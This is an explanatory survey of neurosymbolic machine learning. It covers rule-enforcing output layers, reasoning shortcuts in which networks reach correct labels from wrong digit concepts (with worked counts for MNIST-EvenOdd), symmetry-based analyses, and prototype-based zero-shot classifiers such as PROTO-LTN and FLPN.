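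Suppose the layer processes the first image first and keeps its output at 0.8. At least one image must be a 1, so the second output must be at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The images can't both be ones, so it must also be at most 0.2. The layer lowers the second output from 0.6 to 0.2, and rounding gives 1 and 0. If it processed the second image first, it would keep 0.6 and lower 0.8 to 0.4, and rounding would give 0 and 1. Both results satisfy the rule, so the answer can depend on the order in which the layer processes the outputs.

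Buleshnyi and colleagues tested CCN+ on artificial tasks with random rules about yes-or-no outputs. Compared with the same network without the layer, CCN+ changed accuracy by between +1.0 and −1.6 percentage points, depending on how restrictive the rules were, and these changes were mostly within the margin of error. A simpler procedure, which used an exact solver to find the permitted answer that required the fewest changes to the network's output, raised accuracy by 3.9 points where CCN+ raised it by 1.0, and by 1.6 points where CCN+ lowered it by 1.6. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest that CCN+ does worse because it corrects outputs one at a time.

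Abductive learning works backwards from the label. In the description by Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, each training step goes as follows:

1. The network predicts the most likely concepts.
2. A search finds the concepts nearest to this prediction that satisfy the rules and imply the correct label.
3. The network trains on them as if a person had supplied them.

If the network classifies two digits as 3 and 8 and the label is 5, replacing the 8 with a 2 fixes the sum with a single change, so the second image gets the concept label 2. Often several answers are equally near. When the network classifies both of the earlier images as 1, changing either to a 0 gives the correct sum. The designer could break the tie with the network's probabilities, which are 0.32 for 1 and 0, and 0.12 for 0 and 1. The network would then train on 1 and 0 as certain labels, whereas semantic loss starts with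 the softer targets 0.73 and 0.27. A wrong guess therefore does more immediate damage in abductive learning. However, the search can use any reasoning program, because training doesn't need to calculate gradients through it.

### Whether the rules hold at test time

These methods have more in common than their designs suggest. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, express semantic loss, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks as versions of one calculation, in which the network assigns a weight to each possible assignment, the logic gives it a value and the system adds up the weighted values. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues add that if the network is completely certain of its concepts, the main methods all infer the same label. They differ when the network is uncertain, and in what happens after training:

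| Method | At test time | Main source of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss | The network answers alone and can break the rules | Size of the compiled circuit, during training only |
| DeepProbLog | Labels that contradict the rules have probability 0 | Size of the compiled circuit |
| Logic Tensor Networks | The label with the highest truth value wins, but the result can still break the rules | Number of combinations of objects each formula covers |
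| CCN+ | Corrected outputs always satisfy the rules | Compiling the rules and correcting each output |
| Abductive learning | The rules derive the label from the predicted concepts | The search for consistent concepts |

Semantic loss does not guarantee that outputs follow the rules, and 30% of its grid outputs were not valid paths. DeepProbLog's guarantee is also limited, because the most likely label can conflict with the most likely digits. Suppose each of two images has a probability of 0.4 of showing a 0, 0.3 of a 1 and 0.3 of a 2. The most likely digits are 0 and 0, but their sum has a probability of only 0.16. The sum 2 has a probability of 0.33, because three pairs of digits produce it. The most likely label is therefore 2, even though the most likely digits add up to 0.

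*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) addresses such mismatches by predicting sets of plausible answers instead of single ones. The method uses held-out examples to make each set large enough to contain the truth with a chosen probability, then removes any label that no remaining concepts imply and any concepts that imply no remaining label. If the label set is {5, 6} and the digit pairs are (3, 2) and (8, 2), only 5 and (3, 2) remain. The standard way of building the concept sets requires some examples with concept labels, which are often scarce.

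Konathala and colleagues sought a guarantee for single answers with CASPER, a successor to CCN+ that directly handles concepts with more than two values. It processes the concepts in order and works out which values the earlier choices still allow. If the most likely value is among them, CASPER keeps it. Otherwise, it chooses the most likely permitted value and raises its probability just above the others. In one example, the rules require an object to be yellow, but the network gives yellow a probability of 0.3 and another colour 0.5. CASPER changes these to 0.405 and 0.395.

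CASPER was tested on finding the lowest-cost path across maps from the computer game Warcraft II. On 30 × 30 maps, it always drew a valid path, meaning one that satisfied the rules, while an ordinary network did so 6.4% of the time. But only 12.1% of CASPER's paths had the lowest possible cost, compared with 5.1% for the ordinary network.

The experiments also measured the effect of the rules during training separately from their effect afterwards. When the researchers trained with CASPER and then removed it, 9.4% of the paths were valid. When they trained an ordinary network and added CASPER only after training, all the paths were valid and 11.5% were optimal. Nearly all the benefit came from correcting the final output. In this task, however, every training example included the full correct path. A neurosymbolic predictor trained only on sums needs the rules during training, because they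 provide its only information about the digits.

### How the cost grows with the rules

Sixteen digits have 10¹⁶ possible combinations, far too many to list, but a program that keeps a running total needs to track at most 145 sums. How well compilation works depends on whether it finds this kind of structure. Computer scientists know no efficient method for adding up all permitted assignments in general. In the sorting task, DeepProbLog took 11 seconds to reach perfect accuracy on lists of eight numbers when trained on lists of two, and 245 seconds when trained on lists of six.

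Logic Tensor Networks avoid the sum over assignments but evaluate a formula for every combination of the objects it mentions. A rule about any three images in a batch of 100 produces a million truth values. Abductive learning can also need less computation than the probabilistic methods. But Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues warn that abductive learning and Logic Tensor Networks are both more likely to get stuck in poor solutions that no small change improves.

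Several newer systems approximate the sum. Scallop keeps only the most probable ways of deriving a label, A-NeSI trains a second network to imitate the calculation, and CTSketch compresses the program into a smaller table of numbers. Konathala and colleagues compared these with exact methods, allowing at most five seconds per training example. DeepProbLog and CCN+ could add two digits but ran out of time at sixteen. CASPER guaranteed that the result obeyed the rules and handled 1,024 digits in about 240 seconds per pass through the data, almost the same as CTSketch. The experiment used full supervision, so it shows that CASPER scales but not that it can learn digits from such long sums alone.

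Systems with hand-written shortcuts can still be more accurate than CASPER. DeepSoftLog, which has a special procedure for carrying digits, added pairs of 100-digit numbers correctly 28.0% of the time, compared with 13.8% for CASPER. A classifier that read 99.5% of individual digits correctly would get about 37% of these sums right. DeepSoftLog ran out of time on 256-digit numbers.

CASPER still needs exponential time to compile the rules before training. This time grows in proportion to k^(w+1), where k is the largest number of values a concept can have and w is roughly the largest number of earlier concepts that can jointly restrict a later one. With ten values per concept, this factor is 1,000 if w is 2 and 100 billion if w is 10.

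### Treating concepts as independent

The calculations for the two images multiplied 0.8 by 0.6 to get the probability of two ones. This assumes that the concepts are independent given the images, so knowing the value of one would not change the probabilities for the other. In symbols, p(c | x) = ∏ⱼ p(cⱼ | x). Bortolotti and colleagues describe this assumption as common practice, since systems usually have a separate classifier for each concept. Semantic loss includes it in its definition. The usual versions of DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks also take a separate prediction for each concept, and CCN+ starts from separate outputs and then corrects them.

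The independence assumption restricts what a network can express. Suppose the training data show that exactly one of two concepts is true, but not which one. A sensible prediction would give the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of 0.5 each. No two independent probabilities can produce this. If each concept has a probability of 0.5, then (1, 1) and (0, 0) each get a probability of 0.25, so the rule holds only half the time and the loss is 0.69. The loss reaches zero only when one concept has a probability of 1 and the other 0. Training therefore pushes the network towards full confidence in one answer, even though the data favour neither.

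Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf describe the same effect for any group of concept assignments that fit the data equally well. To deal with it, earlier researchers trained several networks whose predictions differ or, in 2025, used a model that assigns probabilities to whole combinations of concepts. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf instead average a single network's predictions over every exchange of concepts that leaves the label unchanged. If the network predicts (1, 0) with certainty, averaging gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of one half each. In their tests on MNIST tasks, the averaged probabilities reflected the actual error rate better than those of an ensemble, and label accuracy stayed the same. Averaging shows the uncertainty but cannot determine which assignment is correct.

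Buleshnyi and colleagues dropped the independence assumption in another way, using a model that predicts outputs one at a time, each based on the earlier ones. They did not give it the rules for their yes-or-no tasks. At the difficulty level where independent predictions were least accurate, it was 7.5 percentage points more accurate than the independent network, a larger gain than CCN+ or the exact solver achieved. It broke the rules in only 1.1% of cases, compared with 10.5% for the independent network. It could learn the rules because its training examples included the correct value of every output. If only sums had been labeled, it would have had no examples of how the digits go together.

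## Reasoning shortcuts: right answers from wrong concepts

The training loss of a neurosymbolic predictor depends on the labels and the rules, so it is equally low for any concepts that lead to the right labels. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues turned this observation into a definition that lets researchers count the wrong solutions of a task before training a network on it.

### An exact definition

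Let θ stand for all the adjustable numbers in the network. The average log-likelihood of the n training labels is

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ log p_θ(y | x; K)

where the sum runs over the training examples and K is the background knowledge. This is the loss from the earlier examples with its sign reversed. If G stands for the true concepts and C for the predicted ones, the network has taken a reasoning shortcut when two things hold at once:

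L(θ) = max L(θ′) over all θ′, and p_θ(C | X) ≠ p*(G | X)

The network predicts the training labels as well as any network of its kind could, but its concept probabilities differ from the true ones.

Better optimisation doesn't remove a reasoning shortcut because of the first condition. A network with a shortcut already has the maximum likelihood, so the slope of the loss is zero, and a better optimiser would at most reach the same point faster. More gradient steps can improve a network that predicts the wrong concepts because it stopped training too early, since its likelihood is still below the maximum. More examples also don't remove a shortcut if they show the same combinations of concepts, because the shortcut gives the right label for those too.

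Real networks rarely reach the exact maximum, so in experiments the definition applies only approximately.

### Counting the wrong solutions

Suppose the network treats every image of a digit alike. Its behaviour then comes down to a relabelling α, which turns each combination of true concepts g into a combination of predicted concepts α(g). Let β(g) be the label that the rules give for g. Marconato and colleagues proved that the number of relabellings with maximal likelihood is

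Σ_{α ∈ A} 1{ β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in supp(G) }

Here A is the set of relabellings that the network's design allows, supp(G) is the set of concept combinations that occur in the training data, and 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The formula counts the relabellings in A that lead to the right label on every combination in the data. One of these is the correct relabelling, which changes nothing, and the others are all shortcuts.

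The formula assumes that each image determines its concepts, so that no image is ambiguous between a 4 and a 9, and that the rules give exactly one label for each combination of concepts.

A designer can change several parts of the formula. Stricter rules change β, more varied data enlarge supp(G), a more restrictive network shrinks A, and an extra term in the training loss adds another condition inside the braces.

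The sum counts only deterministic solutions, in which the network is certain of its concepts. For methods based on probability, such as DeepProbLog and semantic loss, any weighted mixture of two such solutions also has maximal likelihood, so if there are two solutions, there are infinitely many. However, the independence assumption rules out most of these mixtures. When the task is to add two digits, it rules out all of them, because the total is certain only if both digits are. Logic Tensor Networks have the same deterministic shortcuts but penalise some mixtures. For example, if the rule is "at least one of two concepts is true", an even mixture of "only the first" and "only the second" has a truth value of 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75, below the maximum of 1.

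### MNIST-EvenOdd

MNIST-EvenOdd is a version of MNIST-Addition with most of the digit pairs missing. Marconato and colleagues adapted it from an earlier task to make shortcuts easy to take. Of the 100 ordered pairs of digits, only 16 appear in training. They are these eight, each in both orders:

| Even digits | Odd digits | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 6 | 1 and 5 | 6 |
| 2 and 8 | 3 and 7 | 10 |
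| 4 and 6 | 1 and 9 | 10 |
| 4 and 8 | 3 and 9 | 12 |

All ten digits occur, but an even digit never appears with an odd one. The training set has 6,720 pairs of images.

If the same network processes each image separately, it relabels a digit in the same way wherever the digit appears. To match the labels, its choice for 4 then determines its choices for the other four even digits. For example, if it classifies every 4 as a 5, it must also classify every 6 as a 5, because 4 and 6 have the label 10. It must then classify every 0 as a 1, because 0 and 6 have the label 6, and every 8 as a 7, because 4 and 8 have the label 12. Finally, it must classify every 2 as a 3, because 2 and 8 have the label 10.

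In general, if 4 goes up by a, then 0 and 2 also go up by a, while 6 and 8 go down by a. Every even training pair contains one digit from each group, so its sum doesn't change. There are six choices for a, from 0 to 5, because 0 would become negative if a were lower and 4 would rise above 9 if a were higher.

The odd digits work the same way with their own number b. The digits 1 and 3 go up by b, and 5, 7 and 9 go down by b. Again b can be anything from 0 to 5, since a larger value would take 5 below 0 and a negative one would take 9 above 9. The full list is short enough to print:

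| a or b | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 become | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 become |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 5, 7 | 2, 4, 4, 6, 8 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6, 4, 6 | 3, 5, 3, 5, 7 |
| 3 | 3, 5, 7, 3, 5 | 4, 6, 2, 4, 6 |
| 4 | 4, 6, 8, 2, 4 | 5, 7, 1, 3, 5 |
| 5 | 5, 7, 9, 1, 3 | 6, 8, 0, 2, 4 |

Any row for the even digits can go with any row for the odd digits, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 relabellings that preserve every training sum. One is correct and the other 35 are shortcuts. A solver used in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* also found 35.

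Marconato and colleagues mistakenly give the total as 7 × 7 = 49. They counted the digits that an 8 could become and ruled out 0, 1 and 3, which left seven. But 3 is possible, as the last row of the table shows. They also failed to rule out 2, which would require the 4 to become a 10, and 9, which would require the 0 to become −1. The correct count is six on each side. The error doesn't affect their experiments or their observation that fixing the digits 4 and 9 leaves only the correct solution.

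They trained DeepProbLog, semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks ten times each, and the networks did take shortcuts. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's members that a network finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. On test pairs of the same kind as the training pairs, the average F1 score was between 85% and 99% for the sums and below 1% for the digits. They had chosen the training settings by how well the networks predicted the labels of held-out pairs, as is common, but a network with a shortcut also does well on that check.

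In the runs examined most closely, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks used only three of the ten digits. Only two of the 35 shortcuts use so few: a = 2 with b = 3, which uses 2, 4 and 6, and a = 3 with b = 2, which uses 3, 5 and 7. The second requires the network to distinguish only three groups of images. It classifies 0, 1, 5 and 6 as threes, 2, 3, 7 and 8 as fives, and 4 and 9 as sevens. This is arguably easier than recognising ten digits, which may partly explain why training leads to this shortcut.

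### What happens on new pairs

The shortcuts become visible when an even digit appears with an odd one. With a = 2 and b = 3, the network classifies a 0 as a 2 and a 1 as a 4, so its sum for 0 and 1 is 6 instead of 1. It classifies a 4 as a 6 and a 5 as a 2, so its sum for 4 and 5 is 8 instead of 9.

The error on a mixed pair is always a + b, a − b, or one of these with the opposite sign. In 30 of the 35 shortcuts, a and b are different, so the error is never zero and the network gets all 25 combinations of an even and an odd digit wrong. This happens even when a is 0 and the network recognises every even digit correctly, because the error on the odd digit still makes the sum wrong. In the other five shortcuts, a equals b, and the errors cancel for 13 of the 25 combinations.

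*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* tested networks on these mixed pairs. One method searches the digit pairs that fit each label and chooses between them using only the network's predictions. It got 27% of the digits right but only 5% of the sums. A variant that kept several candidate pairs for each example got 27% of the digits and 4% of the sums. Random guessing among the 19 possible sums would do about as well on the sums. These figures are close to those calculated for a collection of networks with different shortcuts, although some of the errors could have other causes.

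A new rule, such as multiplication, can expose the problem even on familiar pairs. When a = 3, the digits 2 and 8 both become 5, so their sum is still 10 but their product is 25 instead of 16.

### Networks that process the images together

The count of 36 depends on using one network for both images. With a separate network for each image, the left network could classify a 4 as a 5 while the right network classified a 4 correctly. The training pairs then split into four independent groups with six solutions each, and the total rises to 6⁴ = 1,296.

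A network that takes in both images at once has far more freedom, because it can relabel each pair without regard to the others. It could classify 4 and 6 as 9 and 1 but 4 and 8 as 6 and 6. Seven ordered pairs of digits sum to 6, nine to 10 and seven to 12. For the eight training pairs in one order, the number of solutions is therefore

7 × 9 × 9 × 7 × 7 × 9 × 9 × 7 = 15,752,961

The reversed pairs have just as many, independently of the first eight, which makes about 248 trillion in total.

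Complete data don't solve this. Ordinary MNIST-Addition includes all 100 digit pairs, but the same calculation still gives a 79-digit number of solutions for a joint network. A network that processes each image separately has only the correct solution.

Marconato and colleagues checked this by training networks on complete data until 30 for each method had reached a likelihood of at least 0.95. On MNIST-Addition, 83% of the joint networks trained with semantic loss took a shortcut, as did 97% of those trained with DeepProbLog and all of those trained with Logic Tensor Networks. None of the networks that processed the images separately took one. In another task, the label was 1 if an odd number of three bits were 1. A joint network has 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 solutions to this task, and every joint network they trained took a shortcut. Separate processing again removed all the shortcuts.

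Concepts are harder to separate in street photographs. In BDD-OIA, a collection of driving scenes, a system must predict four actions, such as stopping or turning left, from 21 concepts such as "red light" and "person". When one network predicts all 21 concepts together, the number of shortcuts counted by Marconato and colleagues has more than 900 digits. DeepProbLog, trained on the actions alone, had an F1 score of 71% for the actions and 39% for the concepts. For some actions it predicted the same set of concepts whatever the scene contained. Shortcuts only partly explain the low concept score, since a network trained directly on the concept labels reached only 60%.

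### Shortcuts as extra solutions

The equations for MNIST-EvenOdd have several solutions. In April 2026, *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* treated reasoning shortcuts in general as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which a solver must give each variable a value from a fixed list without breaking any constraint. The variables are groups of inputs, such as "all images of a 4", the values are concept names, and the training labels supply the constraints. A task is free of shortcuts if the intended solution is the only one.

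One cause of shortcuts is that the variables can split into groups with no constraints between them. In MNIST-EvenOdd, drawing a line between any two variables that share a constraint gives two separate chains, 0–6–4–8–2 and 5–1–9–3–7. A solver can change the values in one chain without affecting the other, so the total number of solutions is the product of the numbers for each chain.

Connecting the chains may not eliminate every shortcut. Suppose the training set also included a 0 and a 1 with the label 1. The 0 goes up by a and the 1 by b, so a + b would have to be 0. Since neither number can be negative, both would have to be 0, and this one pair would eliminate all 35 shortcuts. If the extra pair were instead a 0 and a 5 with the label 5, it would require only that a equal b, so five shortcuts would remain even though the chains were connected.

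Designers can also require that the relabelling be one-to-one, so that two different digits never get the same name. This removes 34 of the 35 shortcuts in MNIST-EvenOdd. The remaining shortcut has a = b = 5 and swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and 4 with 9. The one-to-one requirement removed every shortcut in only two of eight benchmark tasks.

The theorems in the April paper concern one-to-one relabellings unless stated otherwise. The first theorem shows that if a task has no shortcuts, exchanging two concept names in a valid solution always breaks a constraint. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. In MNIST-EvenOdd, exchanging only 0 and 5 gives 5 + 6 = 11 for a pair with the label 6, and every other single exchange also fails, but making all five exchanges at once produces a shortcut. The paper's own counterexample has three variables arranged in a circle, where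 each value must be one more than the previous one and 0 follows 2. The solutions are (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1), and no single exchange leads from one to another.

Another theorem bounds the number of concept labels needed to identify the intended solution. If there are k shortcuts and r possible names, someone who asks for the true names of variables one at a time needs at least log_r(k + 1) answers, rounded up. Asking about every variable on which the solutions disagree is always enough. The same reasoning applies without the one-to-one requirement. MNIST-EvenOdd has 36 solutions, so the lower bound is log₁₀ 36, rounded up to 2. Two answers are enough if one concerns an even digit and the other an odd digit. The labelled images behind a prototype can supply this kind of information.

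A simple repair procedure follows from this. It finds a shortcut, fixes the correct name of one variable that the shortcut misnames, and repeats. Each round eliminates at least one shortcut, so the procedure ends after at most k rounds. It needed two fixed names for MNIST-EvenOdd and 21 for a simplified version of BDD-OIA. It failed on two of the eight tasks, and a version that chose the names at random also failed on one of these.

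For large tasks, the analysis itself can be difficult. The April paper proves three results about its cost:

- Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A solver can check a proposed shortcut quickly, but a fast general method for proving that none exists would imply that P = NP, which is still an open question.
- Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting all the ways to satisfy a logical formula.
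- Choosing the smallest sufficient set of fixes from a given list is NP-hard. This result allows relabellings that are not one-to-one.

These are worst-case results. The solver took about 0.3 seconds on MNIST-EvenOdd and about half a second on the driving task, where it stopped at a preset limit of 10,000 shortcuts.

### What symmetries explain

The one-to-one shortcut in MNIST-EvenOdd comes from a symmetry. Adding 5 to the digits below 5 and subtracting 5 from the others turns the correct solution into the shortcut, and doing it again restores the correct solution. The April paper defines a symmetry as an exchange of names that turns every solution into a solution. It points out that a task whose only symmetry is leaving every name unchanged can still have shortcuts, since two solutions need not be related by a symmetry.

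*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* took up this question in August 2026. It starts from a flaw in the earlier definition, which exchanges names in the same way for every variable. This makes sense for digits, but not for attributes such as colour, shape and material, which don't share a list of values. Padding the lists to the same length gives misleading results. On CLE4EVR, a benchmark with two objects that each have four attributes, padding left 91% of the pairs of solutions unexplained by any symmetry. Giving each attribute its own exchange of values reduced this to 0%.

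This analysis examines whether symmetries connect all the assignments of concepts within one input that fit its label. They do when the label is the sum of two digits. If the sum is 10, for example, exchanging 2 and 3 in the first position and 8 and 7 in the second turns (2, 8) into (3, 7) and keeps every assignment valid. When the label is a product of 0, symmetries connect only some of the assignments. One symmetry turns (0, 3) into (0, 7), but none turns (0, 3) into (0, 0). A 0 in either position is compatible with all ten digits in the other, while any other digit is compatible only with 0, so no symmetry can exchange 0 with another digit.

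For yes-or-no concepts, the August paper proves that symmetries connect all the valid assignments if and only if the assignments form an *affine coset*. This means that one can obtain them all from a single assignment by flipping certain sets of concepts, and that applying two of these flips in a row gives a flip that is also in the collection. The three-bit task meets this condition because the assignments with the label 1 are 100, 010, 001 and 111, and flipping any two bits of one gives another.

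The rule that a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian does not meet this condition. The valid assignments are "only a red light", "only a pedestrian" and "both", and every flip turns one of them into "neither". Such symmetries therefore can't explain why the car mistakes pedestrians for red lights. Swapping the two concepts would preserve the rule, but the definition only allows swaps among the values of a single concept.

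Other theorems in the August paper cover concepts with more than two values. Symmetries connect all the assignments when the values pair off, as in a sum, or when a rule offers several alternatives that exchanging values turns into one another. They don't always do so when a rule consists only of requirements joined by "and". Across eleven families of rules, the share of solution pairs that symmetries didn't explain ranged from 0% to 99.9999%.

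Checking whether a rule has any symmetry can also be hard. The problem is coNP-complete for circuits of ANDs and ORs without NOT, and at least as hard for general circuits under a standard kind of randomised reduction. It belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class that contains both NP and coNP. For yes-or-no concepts, it is not among the hardest problems in that class unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level. Most theorists believe that this hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes, is infinite.

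The August paper also compared the theory with trained networks. Ten training runs on each of several arithmetic tasks produced 94 cases in which a network predicted the right label from the wrong digits. All 94 involved a product of 0, where a network can misclassify one digit and still predict the right label if the other is a 0. None occurred at the 48 other labels where symmetries connect all the assignments. When the experiment changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, every such error involved 7 instead. Ordinary mistakes on single digits would have produced about 6.2 cases per run, but the networks averaged 9.4, so training seems to have added some.

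Symmetry is not a good predictor of how often networks go wrong, even though about 70% of the 94 wrong assignments were related to the correct one by a symmetry. Symmetries connect all the valid assignments both for a sum and in CLE4EVR, but the trained networks made no such errors on the sum, while twenty networks made 20,223 in CLE4EVR. The three-bit task shows one reason why a symmetry may not lead to errors. Its symmetries flip two of the bits and leave the third unchanged, which a network that treats every bit the same way cannot do.

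## Class prototypes inside logical formulas

*PROTOtypical Logic Tensor Networks (PROTO-LTN) for Zero Shot Learning* (Martone, Manigrasso and colleagues, 2022) combined prototypes with logical rules a year before Marconato and colleagues defined reasoning shortcuts. It had a different purpose, which was to enable a network to recognise classes it had not been trained on. PROTO-LTN is a Logic Tensor Network in which the distance between an image and a prototype determines the truth value of a statement.

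### One predicate for every class

A predicate is the part of a logical statement that applies to an object, such as "is a dog". Conventional Logic Tensor Networks for images have a separate predicate for each class, and each one is a small neural network with its own weights. PROTO-LTN replaces them all with a single predicate that takes both an image x and a class k:

isOfClass(x, k) = exp(−α‖z − cₖ‖²)

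Here z is the image's embedding, cₖ is the prototype of the class, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. In the earlier example, a new image had squared distances of 0.25 and 2.25 from the prototypes for threes and eights. If α is 1, "this is a three" has a truth value of 0.78 and "this is an eight" has 0.11.

Without a softmax, an image that resembles nothing in the training set gets a low truth value for every class. For the distant image at (−10, 0), which the softmax classified as a three with high confidence, both truth values are nearly zero.

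Martone and colleagues do not report how many parameters the single predicate, isOfClass, saves, but the number can be estimated from their formula for the conventional predicate. The conventional predicate has about mD² weights per class, because it gives a weight to every pair of the D numbers in an embedding. Here m is a size setting of at least 1. Their embeddings have 2,048 numbers, so each class would need at least 4.2 million weights, and 50 classes at least 210 million. isOfClass needs no weights of its own if the prototypes are averages of labelled images, and all classes share one network if the prototypes come from written descriptions.

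PROTO-LTN has two axioms, or rules that training tries to make true:

- Every training image belongs to the class on its label.
- No training image belongs to any other class.

In the experiments, the second axiom had a weight of zero, so only the first affected training. "Every" is computed by multiplying the truth values of all the images. These values are exponentials, so the logarithm of their product is a sum, and maximising the truth of the axiom means minimising the total squared distance between images and the prototypes of their classes. Martone and colleagues point out that this is the loss of DEM, a 2017 method that uses no logic. The logical notation could express background knowledge, but this first version didn't include any.

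### Recognising a class from its description

*Zero-shot learning* means recognising classes that have no training images at all. The system gets a description of each class instead, usually a list of numbers that state how strongly attributes such as "striped" or "hooved" apply to it. PROTO-LTN works as follows:

1. An image network, trained beforehand on the large photo collection ImageNet and then kept fixed, turns each training photograph into an embedding.
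2. A second, two-layer network turns the description of each class into a point in the same space, which serves as the prototype.
3. Training adjusts the second network so that each prototype moves towards the photographs of its class.
4. For an unseen class, the trained network turns the description into a new prototype.
5. The system assigns a test photograph to the class with the highest truth value.

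Suppose the training animals include horses, which have hooves but no stripes, and tigers, which have stripes but no hooves. Photographs of horses are mapped to points near (0, 2) and those of tigers to points near (3, 0). The second network could fit both by adding (0, 2) for hooves and (3, 0) for stripes. The description of a zebra, which has both, then gives the prototype (3, 2). A zebra photograph at (2.5, 2) has a squared distance of 0.25 to this prototype, 4.25 to the tiger prototype and 6.25 to the horse prototype, so the system classifies it as a zebra even though the training data contained no zebra photographs.

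However, the zebra prototype is extrapolated, while the other two are based on real photographs. If zebra photographs actually lie around (1, 2), they are closer to the horse prototype, and the system classifies them as horses.

This happened often on AWA2, a collection of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes. The system trained on 40 kinds and had to recognise the other ten. When only those ten were possible answers, it was right 67.6% of the time. When all 50 were possible, a setting called *generalised* zero-shot learning, its accuracy on the unseen animals fell to 32.0%, compared with 83.7% on new photographs of the seen ones.

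PROTO-LTN's scores were close to DEM's, as expected from their shared loss. DEM got 30.5% of the unseen animals right. On CUB, which covers 200 bird species, PROTO-LTN reached 20.8% on unseen species and DEM 19.6%. On SUN, which covers scenes such as kitchens and beaches, DEM was ahead by 0.1 points. The gap was larger only on aPY, a set of everyday objects, where PROTO-LTN reached 17.1% and DEM 11.1%, presumably because of differences in regularisation and tuning.

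### What background rules added

The same group later gave the system some actual background knowledge. In *Boosting zero-shot learning through neuro-symbolic integration*, Manigrasso, Lamberti and Morra (2026) describe the Fuzzy Logic Prototypical Network, or FLPN. It has prototypes for classes, for broader groups of classes and for single attributes, and it trains on six axioms:

- **Labels:** each training image belongs to its labelled class.
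- **Groups:** an image that belongs to a class also belongs to the class's group, so a zebra is an ungulate.
- **Exceptions:** for every seen class, some image still belongs to it after 15 of the less typical attributes have gone from the description. A photograph of a bird from the front may not show its tail.
- **Attributes:** an image has the attributes of its class, at least those that the network detects strongly enough in it.
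- **Similarity:** if two images have very similar embeddings, one belongs to a class exactly when the other does.
- **Dissimilarity:** two images with very different embeddings don't belong to the same class.

The groups come from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. It provided nine groups for the animals and 49 for the birds, but Manigrasso and colleagues could not define any for the scenes. The last two axioms are more like assumptions about how a good embedding space should look than knowledge about animals. They can be wrong, since two species of sparrow may look more alike than a male and a female of one species.

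FLPN also changes isOfClass to apply a softmax to the cosine similarities between the image and the class prototypes, so raising the value for one class lowers it for the others. This matters because FLPN also trains the image network. With PROTO-LTN's single active axiom, a trainable image network could reach a perfect score by mapping every image and prototype to the same point. The predicates for groups and attributes keep the exponential form, because one image can have many attributes.

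To measure what each axiom contributed, Manigrasso and colleagues added them in stages. These are the results on AWA2 with all 50 animals as possible answers:

| Axioms used in training | Unseen animals | Seen animals |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 60.2% | 82.5% |
| Exceptions added | 62.2% | 84.7% |
| Attributes added | 66.4% | 80.2% |
| Groups added | 67.7% | 79.3% |
| Similarity and dissimilarity added | 71.0% | 78.4% |

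Together, the five background axioms raised accuracy on unseen animals by 10.8 points and lowered it on seen ones by 4.1. The axiom about groups, the only one that draws on an outside source of knowledge, contributed 1.3 points, which is less than the standard deviation of 3.0 points across repeated runs of the full system. Some of the gain may not be due to logic, because the stages that introduced attributes and groups added new parts to the network as well as axioms.

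The largest improvement came with labels alone, when FLPN recognised 60.2% of the unseen animals, compared with 32.0% for PROTO-LTN. FLPN had a trainable image network and the softmax, and it lowered the scores of seen classes at test time to offset the bias towards them.

The full results are averages of three runs, with the same type of image network in both systems:

| Benchmark | Seen and unseen classes | PROTO-LTN: unseen, seen | FLPN: unseen, seen |
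|---|---|---|---|
| AWA2 (animals) | 40 and 10 | 32.0%, 83.7% | 67.8%, 85.9% |
| CUB (birds) | 150 and 50 | 20.8%, 54.3% | 71.0%, 78.5% |
| SUN (scenes) | 645 and 72 | 20.4%, 36.8% | 53.5%, 38.5% |
| FLO (flowers) | 82 and 20 | not tested | 58.3%, 89.8% |

Researchers usually rank methods by the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, 2us / (u + s), which is low if either one is low. Manigrasso and colleagues claimed the best result on AWA2 with a harmonic mean of 76.6, but this was the best of their three runs. The average was 74.5, about the same as the 74.6 of an earlier method, CSDR. On the flowers, FLPN averaged 70.7, far below the 89.2 of another earlier method.

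### Newer zero-shot methods

Several methods have since outperformed FLPN, most clearly on birds. The table gives harmonic means for systems that use a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. CoAR-ZSL is an older method from the comparison in the FLPN paper.

| Method | AWA2 | CUB | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLPN (average) | 81.9 | 70.0 | 56.1 |
| CoAR-ZSL | 82.0 | 74.4 | 61.0 |
| RLVC | 80.4 | 81.2 | 57.6 |
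| AAVS | 83.5 | 77.4 | 56.3 |

RLVC comes from *Incentivizing Generative Zero-Shot Learning via Outcome-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Visual Cues* (2026), and AAVS comes from *Learning Adaptive and Visually Aligned Conditions for Generative Zero-Shot Learning* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The image networks had different pretraining, so small gaps in the table mean little.

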